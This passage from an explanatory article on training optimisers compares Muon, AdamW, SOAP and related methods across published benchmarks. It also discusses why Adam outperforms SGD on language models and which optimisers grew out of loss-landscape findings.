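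Step 3 is a Newton–Schulz iteration, which keeps the singular vectors of X and changes each singular value s to as + bs³ + cs⁵. Suppose M has the rows (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5), with singular values 10 and 1. After step 2 they are 0.995 and 0.0995. The five passes turn them into 0.70 and 0.34, then 1.11 and 0.99, 0.72 and 0.71, 1.10 and 1.10, and finally 0.70 and 0.71. The values become almost equal but never settle at exactly 1, because the constants were chosen for speed rather than precision. The update is now about 0.7 times the identity matrix.

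Adam divides each gradient entry by its typical size. If a 2×2 gradient with positive entries stays the same from step to step, Adam turns all four entries into 1. The resulting matrix has singular values 2 and 0, so the update has lost the weaker direction. Adam has the same difficulty in valleys that run diagonally to the weight axes.

Two related optimisers, Shampoo and SOAP, keep more information about past gradients. For a gradient matrix G, Shampoo keeps running averages L of GGᵀ and R of GᵀG, and uses L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4) as its update (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*). If L and R contain only the current gradient, this is exactly the matrix that Muon approximates. SOAP uses L and R to find directions in which the rows and columns are uncorrelated, runs Adam along those directions, and rotates the result back. SOAP needs far more memory than AdamW, which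 needs more than Muon.

Muon updates only the matrices inside the network. AdamW still handles the embeddings (the numbers that represent each token), the biases and usually the output layer. In Akhtar's two language models, Muon updated 27% of the weights in one and 42% in the other.

### How large Muon's advantage is

Early reports put Muon at about twice the speed of AdamW. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 used it for pretraining. The careful comparisons mostly find a smaller gain:

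| Comparison | Largest model (weights) | Batch (tokens) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semenov and colleagues | 720 million | 1 million | AdEMAMix and MARS lead |
| Wen and colleagues | 1.2 billion | at least 0.4 million | Muon, SOAP and Kron lead |
| Khona and colleagues | 72 billion, 8 billion active | 25 to 100 million | SOAP and Muon beat AdamW |
| Akhtar and colleagues | 34 million | 4,096 | Muon leads per token, AdamW per second on language |

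Wen's team tuned eleven optimisers separately, in six settings with models of up to 0.5 billion weights, and extrapolated the hyperparameters to 1.2 billion. They measured speed by the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss. The fastest were all matrix-based methods like Muon, but their speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion weights to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Muon led when the training text had about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb called the Chinchilla ratio. With eight times as much text, SOAP and Kron, a related matrix method, overtook it.

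*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW for models with 0.1 to 4 billion weights. This is a speed-up of 1.11 to 1.18 times, close to Wen's figure for the larger models. The speed-up stayed constant or grew with batch size.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained about 2,900 models and reached a different ranking. AdEMAMix and MARS, which both reduce the noise in the gradient, ranked highest. In short runs with models of 124 million weights, a version of Muon with weight decay on all weights did best, but AdEMAMix overtook it in longer runs. The original Muon, which lacked that weight decay, did worse than AdamW.

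Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of about 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, where noise is a bigger problem and averaging it out helps more. Wen also suspects that Semenov's learning rates for Muon were too low in the larger experiments. Both rankings can therefore be right for the hardware and settings used.

Khona and colleagues tested very large batches, which let training use more processors. AdamW got worse as batches grew beyond 25 million tokens, while Muon and SOAP stayed stable up to 100 million. At 25 million, Muon's benefits were uneven. A 30-billion-weight model trained with Muon averaged 82.5% on mathematics tests, against 79.7% with AdamW, and the two tied on coding at 62.2%. A 72-billion-weight model trained with Muon at twice the batch size did better on coding (63.5% against 59.0%) but worse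 on mathematics (80.8% against 84.0%). Khona and colleagues chose Muon's learning rate by matching the size of its updates to AdamW's. Given Wen's results on copied settings, this choice may understate or overstate the difference between the optimisers.

Differences in pretraining loss can lead to differences in performance after fine-tuning. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) compares models of 1.2 billion weights on grade-school mathematics after fine-tuning with AdamW. With the Chinchilla-optimal amount of pretraining text, the model pretrained with AdamW scored 16.7% and the one pretrained with Muon scored 17.7%. With eight times as much text, the scores were 27.8% and 30.8%.

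An optimiser that reaches a lower loss on the same data can lose that advantage if its steps take longer. Akhtar and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW on two small language models and two vision transformers, tuning each on 23 settings. With equal data, Muon had a lower test loss in all 20 paired runs. With equal training time, it did better than AdamW on the vision tasks but worse on the language models. Muon's update took 56% to 70% of the total training time, compared with 6% to 9% for AdamW's.

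That figure doesn't apply to large models. The iteration in step 3 takes the same computation at any batch size, while the gradient takes more for larger batches, so the iteration's share of each step shrinks as batches grow. Akhtar's batches had 4,096 tokens, a hundredth of the smallest that Wen used. Wen also cites work that brings the extra time per step below 10%.

Akhtar's tuning results match AlgoPerf's. With a setting picked at random from the 23, Muon's validation loss, averaged over the run, was 13.7% higher than with the best setting, and AdamW's was 7.5% higher. With five random settings to choose from, the gaps shrank to 1.7% for Muon and 0.4% for AdamW.

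The gain also varies with the type of network. *OmniOpt* (2026) compared optimisers on three image networks and found that a different one did best on each, with Muon gaining most on transformer-style designs. In *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025), SOAP was the best per step and Muon a close second. But a pass through the data took 1.72 times as long with SOAP as with AdamW, and 1.45 times as long with Muon, so most of their lead disappeared when measured by training time.

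### Why Adam beats SGD on language models

Benchmarks show which optimiser is faster but not why. The best-studied question is why Adam does much better than SGD on language models but often only about as well on images. Researchers proposed explanations only years after Adam had become the standard choice.

Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues argued in 2020 that Adam beats SGD on language models because of noise in the gradients. In a language model, the gradient of one batch was occasionally very far from the true gradient, though much more often than a normal distribution would predict. In an image network, the differences were close to normally distributed. One extreme batch can move SGD's weights a long way in a bad direction, whereas Adam limits the step by dividing by the typical gradient size. SGD did better with clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set limit.

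In 2023, Frederik Kunstner and colleagues found that Adam improved more than SGD as batches grew and the noise fell, and that it kept its lead when every step used all the data. If noise were the main cause of the gap between them, the gap should have shrunk and then vanished. With large batches, Adam behaved much like sign descent with momentum, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its averaged gradient. Semenov's results fit this, since the sign-based optimisers Lion and Signum did badly with batches of 16,000 tokens and much better with 131,000.

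In 2024 Kunstner and colleagues proposed that rare words explain why Adam outperforms gradient descent on language models. A few words are very common, but the many rare ones together make up much of the text. Suppose that each word has its own weight θ and adds ½p(θ − 1)² to the loss, where p is its frequency. The curvature is then 0.1 for a word with a frequency of 10% and 0.0001 for one with a frequency of 0.01%. With a learning rate of 10, gradient descent fits the common word in one step, but reduces the error on the rare one by only 0.1% per step, so it needs about 4,600 steps to shrink that error a hundredfold. Together, 5,000 such rare words would make up half of the text. Sign descent moves the weights of common and rare words equally fast.

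"Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models" (Kunstner et al., 2024) shows that SGD learns rare words much more slowly than common ones, and that Adam mostly doesn't have this problem. The paper also reproduces the gap between SGD and Adam in image networks and simple linear models by making some classes rare. This is strong evidence that rare classes cause the gap, because it appeared without language or transformers.

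Rare words cause a kind of bad conditioning that Adam's rescaling can fix, because each word has its own weights in the last layer. Meterez and colleagues found most of the large eigenvalues in that layer.

The last layer can't be the whole problem, however. Muon runs usually train that layer with AdamW and still beat AdamW alone on most language models, so the gain must come from the matrices inside the network. Noise still matters when choosing among the better optimisers, as the disagreement between Semenov and Wen shows, even if it doesn't explain why SGD falls so far behind.

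Other landscape explanations also came after the methods they explain. The river-valley picture explained a learning-rate schedule that practitioners were already using, although it led Kaiyue Wen and colleagues to a variant that reuses computation from earlier runs. Jordan's group justified Muon by observing that a few directions dominate the updates of Adam and SGD, which is a fact about the updates rather than a measurement of the loss surface.

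### Methods that came from landscape findings

The saddle-point argument led Dauphin and colleagues to propose the saddle-free Newton method in the same 2014 paper. Newton's method divides the slope in each direction by the curvature, so negative curvature reverses the step and sends the weights towards the saddle. The saddle-free method divides by the absolute value of the curvature instead. On the loss ½(x² − y²), starting from (1, 0.1), Newton's method jumps to the saddle at (0, 0), while the saddle-free method goes to (0, 0.2), which is farther from the saddle along y, the direction of negative curvature.

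The method worked in tests on small networks but never became a standard tool. It was not entered in either AlgoPerf round, and Wen and Semenov did not include it in their comparisons. The closest relative they compared is Kron, which descends from a method that Xi-Lin Li designed to handle both negative and positive curvature. Plain gradient methods turned out to escape most saddles without help, so the argument was more useful as a reason not to worry about bad minima than as a basis for designing an optimiser.

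Weight averaging has a clearer link to the landscape. After finding the low-loss paths between trained networks, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues proposed in 2018 to average the weights a single run passes through at a high learning rate. Two entries in the first AlgoPerf competition built on this idea by averaging recent weights on top of NAdamW. One was about 8% faster than the baseline and the other about 9% slower. But the technique is decades older than the landscape work, and the benchmark's most successful use of it, Schedule-Free AdamW, draws on the older theory of averaging.

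Sharpness-aware minimisation came directly from the idea of flat minima, but neither AlgoPerf round included it. It computes two gradients per step, so to be faster it would have to reach a target in fewer than half as many steps as the optimiser it modifies.

There is little reason to expect an optimiser that finds flatter solutions to rank higher. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the runs with lower loss ended in narrower basins, and Yu and Morozov's L-BFGS and SGD solutions did about equally well on new images. Raw sharpness is also hard to compare between optimisers. For Adam, the stability limit applies to the curvature after rescaling, so two equally good runs can end with very different Hessians. A proper test would require tuning each optimiser on several tasks, measuring flatness in a way that rescaling doesn't affect, and checking whether flatness predicts the validation score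 better than the training loss does.
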